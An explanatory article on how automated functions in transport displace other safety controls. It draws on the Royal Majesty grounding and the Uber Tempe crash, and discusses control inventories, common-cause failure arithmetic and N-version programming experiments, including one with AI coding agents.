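# Autonomy reliance in transport: when an automated function displaces other safety controls

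## What autonomy reliance is and how it differs from redundancy

In transport, autonomy reliance is dependence on an autonomous function to the exclusion of other safety controls. An autonomous function senses, decides and acts without a person deciding each step, as a ship's autopilot does, whether or not it uses machine learning. A safety control is a device, human action or procedure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Operators usually add automation alongside existing controls. They may later remove those controls, switch them off or stop practising them, so that no other control is in place when the automated function eventually fails. The problem is older than current AI. One well-documented case happened at sea in 1995 and involved an autopilot sold in 1988.

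### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from testimony, equipment tests and the ship's automatic log. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is the source for the account that follows.

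The ship took its position from GPS. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and they had painted over it at least twice. The investigators could not establish what broke it. As designed, the receiver responded to the loss of satellite signals by switching to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, the ship's speed and its compass heading. In this case, the calculation did not allow for wind or current pushing the ship sideways.

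The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second. It showed SOL (invalid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. It changed a flag in its data stream from valid to invalid. It also closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it.

The autopilot came from a different company, STN Atlas, whose designers had not programmed it to read that flag. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or nothing, so the autopilot treated anything labelled GPS as a satellite position. For about 33 hours it steered to keep the estimated position on the programmed track, while an east-north-easterly wind and sea carried the ship itself west-south-west.

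The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot and the receiver were now both calculating position from the same compass and speed log, so their results were practically identical and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

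The ship also carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which used signals from radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare the two, and the crew had selected GPS, as they normally did. The master (the ship's captain) had required the officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour as a check, but they plotted GPS coordinates, so the plots were bound to agree with the display, which used the same coordinates. The second officer testified that he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed and did not use it to verify GPS. The chief officer said that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship probably being more than ten miles off its track by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately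 cross-checking.

The echo sounder measures the depth of water under the hull. The officers normally set its alarm to 3 metres, but it was at 0, the harbour setting. At 3 metres, the alarm would have sounded several times as the ship crossed the outlying shoals, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. One of the two main radars was off, as was usual in good weather. The second officer had reduced the range of the other from 12 miles to 6. The longer range would have shown him Nantucket.

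Visibility that evening was at least ten miles. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he accepted it as the right one because GPS showed the ship on track. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never found the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also acknowledged but did not act on lookouts' reports of a yellow light, then several high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and then blue and white water dead ahead.

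### How an operation loses a control

The autopilot was a fully autonomous function. It took in a position, worked out a correction and steered the ship without a person deciding each correction. The other safety controls were devices (Loran-C, the echo sounder, the radars), people's actions (keeping a lookout, identifying buoys) and procedures (the hourly plot, the order to call the master if an expected buoy did not appear). Most of these were physically present on the night, so an inventory of equipment would have found little missing.

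Displacement is the loss of a safety control because an autonomous function is present. The control may be gone, disabled, neglected or unable to act. Loran-C is a clear case of neglect, because the set worked but the officers made no effective use of it. The lookouts kept looking, but they reported to an officer who had already decided from a screen where the ship was, so their reports could not change its course. The hourly plot is the strangest case, because the officers kept doing it faithfully after it no longer served as a check.

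The depth alarm is harder to classify. The NTSB established that it was set to zero but not why. Somebody may have forgotten to change it on leaving port, which can also happen on a ship with no autopilot. The automation may explain why it stayed at zero for the whole passage, while three officers took turns on the bridge, all of them satisfied with the map display. A workable test for such cases is whether the control would have been in proper use without the autonomous function. For the depth alarm the answer is "perhaps", and the test will often be just as inconclusive in other cases.

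The watch officers were not responsible for much of what went wrong. Majesty Cruise Line, which owned the ship, had the GPS receiver configured to fall back automatically to dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that during construction it heard only that Loran-C would back up the GPS. The bridge layout put both receivers where the officer at the console could not easily read them. A company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. The company had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator training.

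Displacement can also be open policy rather than neglect. The NTSB describes a movement in the shipping industry, under way since the 1980s, towards "one-person watchkeeping", in which an officer stands watch alone with an integrated bridge system and the owner saves the cost of the lookout. Several classification societies, which set construction rules for ships, published rules or guidelines for such bridges. When a manager decides that the automation makes the lookout unnecessary, the automation has displaced the lookout, whether or not the decision is right.

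### The contrast with redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one of them fails. The Royal Majesty had two receivers that could supply a position, and its dead-reckoning mode was another form of redundancy, meant to keep positions coming when satellite signals were lost. The mode worked as designed, but it took over so smoothly that it hid the antenna failure from everyone who might have acted on it.

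How much a second means is worth depends on its independence, the property that the failure of one control does not make the failure of another more likely. Loran-C had this to a high degree, since a broken GPS cable could not affect a radio signal from the shore. The position-fix alarm had it only while the satellites were supplying the position. Once the receiver fell back to dead reckoning, the alarm was comparing one estimate with a near copy of itself. (The arithmetic of redundancy, in which small failure probabilities multiply into tiny ones, holds only for independent failures.)

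Redundancy adds another means of doing the same job, whereas autonomy reliance removes the other means or leaves them in name only. Either can be present without the other. A ferry might have three autopilot computers that vote on every rudder command, so that if one fails, the other two outvote it and the ferry holds its course. But if all three take their position from one receiver, and the crew no longer fix the ship's position by landmarks because the computers have never been wrong, a false position from the receiver will pass through all three computers and nobody will notice. That ferry has triplicated computers and severe autonomy reliance. A fishing boat with one autopilot and a skipper who checks the chart against the shore every quarter of an hour has no redundancy in its steering and hardly any autonomy reliance.

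Redundancy can even encourage autonomy reliance. A triplicated system fails less often, so people have fewer reasons to keep up the older checks and a reasonable argument for dropping them. Good service alone seems to have had this effect on the Royal Majesty. The NTSB thought the officers may have come to see two independent sources of position as unnecessary because GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years.

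### Overreliance, complacency and bias

"Autonomy reliance" is not a standard term. Accident investigators more often write of overreliance, and the NTSB lists the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in its statement of probable cause. Psychologists use two narrower terms, both with a substantial experimental literature. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its possible failures require. Automation bias is following an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other information. Both occurred on this voyage. Officers on three watches showed complacency when they copied coordinates from the GPS screen without registering the letters SOL and DR on the same screen. The chief officer showed bias when he relied on the display, which showed the ship on track, and accepted a buoy he had not seen.

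Short GPS dropouts, which the officers called "chopping", had also shaped the crew's habits in the months before the accident. The letters SOL and DR appeared each time, but the loud position-fix alarm usually sounded too, and the radar map jumped about. The officers therefore had good reason to think that bad GPS data would be obvious. The NTSB uses a term from the human-factors researchers Wiener and Curry, "primary/backup inversion", for the way people come to treat the backup warning as the main one and stop looking at the real main one.

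All three terms describe how a person at the controls behaves. Displacement is broader, because a designer, an installer or a manager can cause it long before the voyage, even if nobody on the bridge behaves badly. This difference affects the choice of remedy. Retraining the second officer would have helped with his complacency, but it would not have connected the external alarm or let the autopilot compare its two receivers. In its finding of cause, the NTSB named the company's training and the design of the bridge system as well as the officers, so it did not treat overreliance as a purely personal failing, although the word tends to draw attention to the person.

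Official guidance on AI has started to list a similar risk. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which includes transport, to address "cross-sector AI risks impacting the safety and security of U.S ..." (DHS, 2024). The guidelines sort those risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had set out the same categories in December 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, gives CISA's description of the last category as "deficiencies or inadequacies in the planning, structure, implementation, or execution of AI" that make a system break down or behave in unintended ways that harm infrastructure.

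*Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, by the technology writer Reed, lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as the common failures of AI design and implementation. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, instead lists "over/under reliance on AI". Neither includes a definition of autonomy from the department, and the two labels may not mean quite the same thing. Both summaries treat the problem as a failure of design and implementation, so it concerns whoever chose and installed the system as well as the operator. Separate guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, comes closer to describing displacement. It names "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of putting AI into the systems that run essential services.

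It is hard to tell from this how common the failure is. The department based its guidelines partly on 17 risk assessments by the federal agencies responsible for each sector, and GAO found that only one addressed the likelihood of the risks it listed. None combined likelihood with severity into a level of risk.

### Why heavy use of automation is not itself the risk

Hogan Lovells' phrase rightly includes under-reliance, because ignoring a good instrument is also dangerous. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which the most common equipment problem was the misuse or nonuse of radar. If the Royal Majesty's crew had switched off the autopilot and steered by hand, but still plotted from the same GPS screen, they would have worked harder without knowing the ship's position any better.

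Some jobs are also beyond people. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, where a human in the loop would be too slow to prevent a cascade of failures. They accept full automation for routine or time-critical tasks, provided that it runs within predefined safety limits and has a fallback, meaning something the operation can do when the automated function is unavailable or wrong. They also point to recent international standards work on putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The paper makes an argument about governance and does not test any system, but it sets the right condition, which is that an operation may hand a task over to a machine entirely as long as something else still guards against the hazard.

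The check on an automated function need not be a person. One of the NTSB's recommendations to STN Atlas was a bridge system that takes positions from several independent receivers, compares them and alerts the crew to changes in their accuracy. The investigators thought that an autopilot that compared its receivers and sounded an alarm for any discrepancy might have prevented the Royal Majesty's grounding. A ship with such a system would be more heavily automated than the Royal Majesty but would depend less on any one part of its automation, as long as the officers treated the alarm as one check among several and kept verifying it.

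## Listing the safety controls and finding those that have been lost

Anyone assessing an operation for autonomy reliance needs a list of its safety controls, noting what each one depends on and whether anybody still performs it. A list of equipment is not enough to reveal that reliance, as the Royal Majesty case showed.

### The control inventory

The assessor starts with one hazard, stated narrowly enough to picture, such as "the car hits someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk". "Collision" is too broad, because a control that guards against one sort of collision may do nothing about another.

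The next step is to list everything that prevents this hazard from causing harm or limits the harm, first for the operation before the autonomous function was introduced and then for the operation today. The earlier list is harder to write. Old manuals, staff rosters and the vehicle maker's specification help, but people who did the work often remember checks that nobody recorded. If the operation has always been automated, the earlier list can cover an ordinary crewed equivalent instead.

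A human driver needs several lines on the list, because the same person looks for hazards, predicts what other road users will do and brakes. Automation may take over some of these jobs and leave others with nobody to do them. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, describes people as both a source of risk and a safeguard against it. Its examples of risk mitigation include avoiding a hazardous operation, monitoring it and recovering from a failure. These examples can help identify controls that are not equipment, such as a rule against sailing in fog.

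For each control, the assessor records four things:

- Who or what performs it. This should be a particular device or job, since "the crew" is too vague to check.
- What information it uses, traced back to the sensor. The Royal Majesty's hourly plot would have looked healthy on the list until someone wrote "GPS display" beside it.
- How much time it has, from the moment it could first pick up the hazard to the last moment when acting would help. A person who needs three seconds and has two is not a control.
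- Whether it still works when the autonomous function is wrong.

The last entry needs the most care because the main system can be wrong without being off. Many backups start when it reports a fault, so they are useless if it keeps running on bad information without reporting one. The assessor should therefore imagine a specific error that produces no fault message and work out what each control would do.

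Controls that depend on people need a further check, for motivation as well as ability. *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems* (Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues, 2019) defines meaningful human control as a competent person being "able and motivated" to influence the system in the right way at the right time. A supervisor who has the skill and a working stop button but no reason to expect trouble lacks the motivation.

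The list for today's operation may also contain new controls. Johnsen and colleagues studied a Norwegian hospital where 21 driverless carts carry food, medicine and laundry. Some carts hit forklifts because their laser sensors detected the free space underneath, so the hospital fitted a rubber skirt below the forklift that the sensors could detect. The carts also need clear corridors and an operator in a control centre. All of these controls belong on the list, and any of them can be lost later. The hospital's operating statistics were so poor that the researchers had to interview people to find out how often things went wrong, which is a good reason not to build an inventory from records alone.

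### Ranking the controls and putting them in order

The hierarchy of controls, an idea from workplace safety, helps to show how much a missing control matters. It ranks controls by how little they depend on people behaving correctly every time. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then substituting something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as guards and automatic cut-offs, then administrative controls such as rules and training, and finally protective equipment. For a company testing a self-driving car, elimination would mean using a closed track, and substitution might mean driving more slowly. Automatic emergency braking is an engineering control, and a ban on phones is an administrative one. Pedestrians do not wear protective equipment, but a softer bumper does a similar job.

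The layers-of-protection approach, which comes from the chemical industry, lists controls in the order in which they act. In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps the process within limits. If it fails, an alarm alerts an operator, and if the operator fails, the plant shuts down automatically. Physical containment and emergency services are the last layers. A layer counts only if it can still work after the earlier ones have failed, and this independence needs its own tests.

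AI developers often call their risk controls "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI guardrails, suggests that this view may be too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose AI. The word covers both checks that developers build into an AI model through training and filters, and simpler, conventionally engineered devices outside the model that limit what it can do. For an AI function in a vehicle, the top of the hierarchy of controls is a decision not to give the model the task, followed by a separate speed limiter or braking system, and then human review. Checks inside the model belong on the same line of the inventory as the model, because one fault could disable both.

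The hierarchy can also mislead, because replacing a watchful person with an automatic system looks like a move up from an administrative control to an engineering one. A manager may therefore cite the hierarchy as a reason to remove the person. But an autonomous function that drives the car can cause a collision as well as prevent one, so it needs controls of its own, and the watchful person may have been the main one.

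### How controls are lost

Managers may remove a control to save money or to get more work from the same staff. This is the easiest loss to find, because it shows up in rosters and budgets. For example, shipowners hoped that one-person bridges would let them do without lookouts.

Engineers may disable a control because it interferes with the new function. The hardware stays in place and may still pass a test, so the assessor has to check the control with the autonomous function running. Checking legal compliance may not reveal the loss, because the law does not require every useful safety device.

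A control may still be documented after people have stopped performing it, or may never have been performed as written. The assessor should ask for evidence of the last few times someone performed it, including times when nothing was wrong, because a file that contains only violations cannot show how often anyone checked.

Finally, a control can be lost by becoming dependent on the function it should check, as the hourly plot did. Only the entry for the information it uses will show this. Human supervisors can also lose their independence this way if they wait for an alert from the system they supervise.

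### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which steered, braked and accelerated on routes Uber had already mapped. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

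The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not include jaywalking as a likely goal for a pedestrian. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

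The software then held back emergency braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator had looked up from her phone about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a backup triggered by a fault message would not have started.

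In the inventory below, "before" means the car as Volvo sold it, together with Uber's test procedures up to autumn 2017. The last column is a judgement based on the NTSB's findings.

| Control | Before | On the night | Information and time | Works if the driving system is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Active whenever someone drove the car | Off, because Uber's system was driving | Volvo's own radar and camera; in simulation, a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braking at 1.4 | Yes, if left on |
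| Second operator | In the passenger seat, recording unusual events on a laptop | Absent | Own view of the road; a few seconds to call out a warning | Yes, if looking up |
| Attention of the operator in the driver's seat | Watched the road while a colleague recorded events | Looking down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds | Own view of the road; 2 to 4 seconds if attentive, about 1 in fact | Yes, if watching |
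| Prompt emergency braking | Volvo's system could brake to avoid a crash or soften it | Uber's software waited one second and would not brake hard merely to soften a crash | Uber's own sensors; 1.2 seconds, of which the delay used 1 | No, it was part of the same system |
| Company oversight | Supervisors could review video from the car, and colleagues could report phone use | Supervisors rarely reviewed video, and no colleague was in the car | Inward-facing camera; months in which to act | Yes, if someone watched the video |

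Uber's tests had a human monitor, a camera pointed at that monitor, a phone ban and a car with factory-fitted emergency braking. But the braking was off and nobody routinely watched the video, so the only check left outside Uber's software was one person's attention. The NTSB found that the monitor spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. According to records, the phone was streaming a television programme throughout.

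The NTSB concluded that Volvo's systems might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian function was also rated only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling just above that speed when the simulated braking began. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, provided stronger evidence by repeating the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

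An attentive operator would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear line of sight and that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough to see her. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

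### Decisions and drift

Three of the losses in the table resulted from decisions, and Uber had a reason for each. Uber and Volvo both considered their braking systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not choose between competing commands. Switching off Volvo's system solved these real engineering problems, but it removed a control that Uber did not fully replace. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's. Switching off Volvo's system broke no federal safety standard, because the law did not require cars to have it.

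Uber moved from two operators to one in September and October 2017. It described this as an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road, and said that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including GM's Cruise, used two. Uber's argument about the tablet was correct, but it covered only the second operator's official job. The second operator also watched the road and, by being there, reminded the driver to keep watching. An inventory of job descriptions would have left out both of these functions, so the assessor also has to ask what people do in practice.

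The one-second delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. In that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Braking at once would not have avoided Herzberg, because by then the car needed to brake harder than Uber's software allowed, but it could have reduced the speed of impact.

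The other two losses look more like drift, in which a control weakens without anyone deciding to give it up. The operator chose to watch a programme, but for Uber the loss of her attention was drift, since company rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel. The NTSB treated her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

It is harder to say whether company oversight was a control that had been lost, because there is no sign that it had ever been regular. Uber said that managers checked videos at random, but it could not document how often because it kept records only of checks that found an infraction. It also said that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so the company knew that operators broke it. Investigators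 found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video.

These losses made one another worse. If managers usually checked a video only after a report, and colleagues were among the people expected to make reports, then removing the colleague from the car also removed much of the reason to check the video. Uber's delayed braking relied on the operator while the company was giving her more to do and taking away her colleague. Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, whom the software was not designed to anticipate, so the operator was by design the main control for this hazard. A manager who reviewed each decision separately might have found them all tolerable. Nobody in Uber's testing group had the dedicated job of reviewing them together, because the group had no safety division and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

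### Moral hazard as an explanation

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a 2020 paper by Morris, Maddalon and Miner from NASA's Langley Research Center, uses an idea from insurance to explain why a trained operator would stop watching a car that she knew was experimental. Moral hazard exists when someone feels comfortable taking undue risks because another party will bear the cost if things go wrong. For example, a motorist whose policy pays for every scratch has little reason to park carefully. Insurers respond with a deductible, a part of each claim that the motorist has to pay.

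The paper divides the moral hazard of autonomy into two categories. In one, risk moves from one party to another, as when the owner of an autonomous system introduces it without accepting full responsibility for its failures. In the paper's example, a seller guarantees a drone's safety while hiding that it tends to lose navigation. A student buys it to film a parade, and it falls on a member of the marching band. A seller who disclosed the known faults and offered no guarantee would not create a moral hazard in this sense.

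In the other category, people come to trust the machine and shift risk onto it by behaving less carefully around it. A pedestrian who expects every autonomous car to stop may step out in front of one. The paper also cites a driver in Arizona who illegally drove around a Waymo self-driving car because it waited too long at a junction. The driver was apparently confident that such a cautious car would not be dangerous.

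Morris and colleagues place the Tempe operator in this second category. They suggest that the car's reliable driving had led her to feel insured against loss, and they reject the idea that she cared more about television than about human life. They say that she watched television for 36% of the drive, slightly above the NTSB's figure for looking down. Their explanation is plausible, but it differs less from the NTSB's than they claim, since the NTSB also connected her distraction with complacency and never said that she valued entertainment above lives. There is no direct evidence of what she believed. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

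The insurance analogy is also weak here, because software cannot pay for an accident. Herzberg was killed, and the operator had reason to fear for her job. The analogy fits Uber's management better, because removing the second operator let the company test more cars while people crossing the road bore part of the added risk without having agreed to it. The paper does not apply its first category to Tempe, but an assessor can use that category to ask who gained from removing each missing control and who would be hurt if it were needed.

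Where risk moves between parties, the paper recommends policy and legal liability, much as other industries use inspections, guarantees and penalties to align incentives. Where people trust a machine too much, it recommends teaching them what the system cannot do and designing the system to discourage carelessness. Its ideas for cars include collecting comments from the public, fitting warning signs, making the car less cautious, and having it occasionally take unexpected but safe actions so that other drivers do not assume they can predict it. The paper concedes that people tend to ignore signs they see often, and that its list is "not even practical" but only shows that options exist. Making a car less cautious could also reduce safety, and might not change how other people behave.

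They also call the paper as a whole speculative and of uncertain relevance. It reports no experiment and tests none of its remedies. Assessors would therefore do better to use moral hazard as a guide to where to look than to treat it as an established cause of any particular accident.

### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. The changes the NTSB describes correspond closely to the controls that had been lost. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's software drove. In about nine months, Uber had resolved the conflict that had been the reason for disabling them, by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which system should have priority when both tried to brake.

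A second operator returned to the passenger seat to record events and help monitor the road. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

Uber phased out the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the limit in Tempe had been 45 mph. The result therefore does not show that the software could have done without the delay at the higher speed. The lower speed was itself one of the stronger changes, because it made any collision less dangerous whether or not the software, the Volvo brakes or either operator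 responded to the pedestrian in time.

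## Checking whether the backups are independent

After listing the controls that still exist, the assessor has to find out whether one fault could disable several of them. A backup that fails along with the main system adds almost no protection, even if its own record is good.

### How redundancy protects a transport operation

The simplest redundant design duplicates a channel, the whole chain from a sensor through a computer to the brake, rudder or signal it controls. If the first channel stops, the second takes over. Two working channels can also check each other, but a disagreement does not show which is right. Where stopping is safe, detecting a disagreement is enough. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden that runs two separately written programs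 and turns the signals red if their results differ. The Airbus A310 also uses two programs to control its slats and flaps. If the programs' outputs differ too much, the system disconnects after a set delay, and the crew can still land using backup procedures.

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so designers often give its essential functions three or more channels and a voter, which passes on the majority answer. They may also make the channels dissimilar. A dissimilar control works on a different principle from the control it backs up, or uses different information, as Loran-C did on the Royal Majesty.

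Certification rules for airliners require that no single failure be catastrophic. This principle drew wide attention with the Boeing 737 MAX, on which one faulty sensor could trigger repeated nose-down commands. Catastrophic combinations of failures must be "extremely improbable". Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the US Federal Aviation Administration defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of that model. In practice, engineers take it to mean at most one failure in a billion flight hours. The single-failure rule also requires designers to look for shared parts, because if one cable powers two channels, its failure stops both.

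### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a channel fails on one in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the operation needs that channel, such as when a pedestrian steps in front of a car. If two such channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Common-cause failure is the failure of several controls from one shared cause, such as the same software fault or bad input. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include it. It splits each channel's failures into a fraction β that comes from shared causes and disables every channel, and a remainder that strikes each channel separately. If p is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is approximately

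βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails about once in 20,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as it would if the two failed independently. Nearly all of those failures come from the shared causes.

| Arrangement | Fails about once in |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 demands |
| Two independent channels | 1,000,000 |
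| Two identical channels, 5% shared causes | 20,000 |
| Three identical channels, any one of which is enough | 20,000 |
| Three identical channels with majority voting | 19,000 |
| Two identical channels plus a dissimilar control that misses one case in ten | 200,000 |

A third identical channel lowers the risk by less than 2%, because it helps only when the channels fail separately, which was already rare. With majority voting, three channels do slightly worse than a pair in which either channel is enough, since any two failures now make the vote fail. Adding a dissimilar control cuts the risk about tenfold, even though it fails a hundred times as often as either channel. Reducing β, the shared fraction of failures, also helps. If the operator can bring it down from 5% to 1%, the original pair fails about once in 91,000 demands. No number of extra identical channels could achieve that rate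 with β at 5%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every channel has the same failure rate, that each shared cause disables all of them, and that all other failures are independent. A real power surge might spare one of three channels. The model also uses one value of β for every kind of fault, although β is 100% for a programming error in two copies of the same software. The 5% used here is an illustration, and an operator seldom sees enough joint failures to measure its own figure.

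Giving the dissimilar control a one-in-ten miss rate also assumes that the rate holds for demands that both channels have already failed to handle. A lookout who spots nine hazards in ten over a year may spot far fewer in the fog that blinded the cameras.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Duplication works well for hardware because parts that wear out usually do so at different times. Software fails because of design faults, not wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to such faults. N-version programming is an attempt to extend that success to software. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, in the hope that different people will make different mistakes, and a voter compares the outputs.

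Knight and Leveson tested that hope with 27 programs, nine from students at the University of Virginia and 18 from students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program performed a task that came from an aerospace company, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

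Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of the two. All the common faults the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them.

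A better explanation, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the two fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall failure rates, even if the programmers never copied code or communicated. Two channels avoid this problem only to the extent that different inputs are hard for each, which is the argument for using dissimilar controls.

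### The critics and the value of imperfect voting

The experiment drew fierce criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. They called the student programmers' development process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

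Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but a voter is defeated when programs fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test it, on 20 programs, and rejected it. The reply is convincing about independence, since none of the critics had shown that separately written programs fail independently. It does not refute the critics' suggestion that a better process would reduce the overlap in failures, but neither side had evidence for that. All these experiments used students and small programs.

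Both sides could agree that voting helped. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three, a nearly twentyfold improvement. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the voted rate would have been about one in a million. An assessor who assumed independence would have understated the risk by a factor of roughly 40.

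Testing alone cannot show that backups are independent for the most critical functions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. A billion hours of testing would be about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

### Whether learned systems fail together

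Machine learning gives an operator new ways to obtain a second channel, but that channel may not be independent of the first. Two object detectors from different companies may have learned from similar road scenes and may both lack examples of the same rare situations. The clearest recent measurements of shared errors come from language models and the code they write, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about vehicles.

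*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The experiment used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

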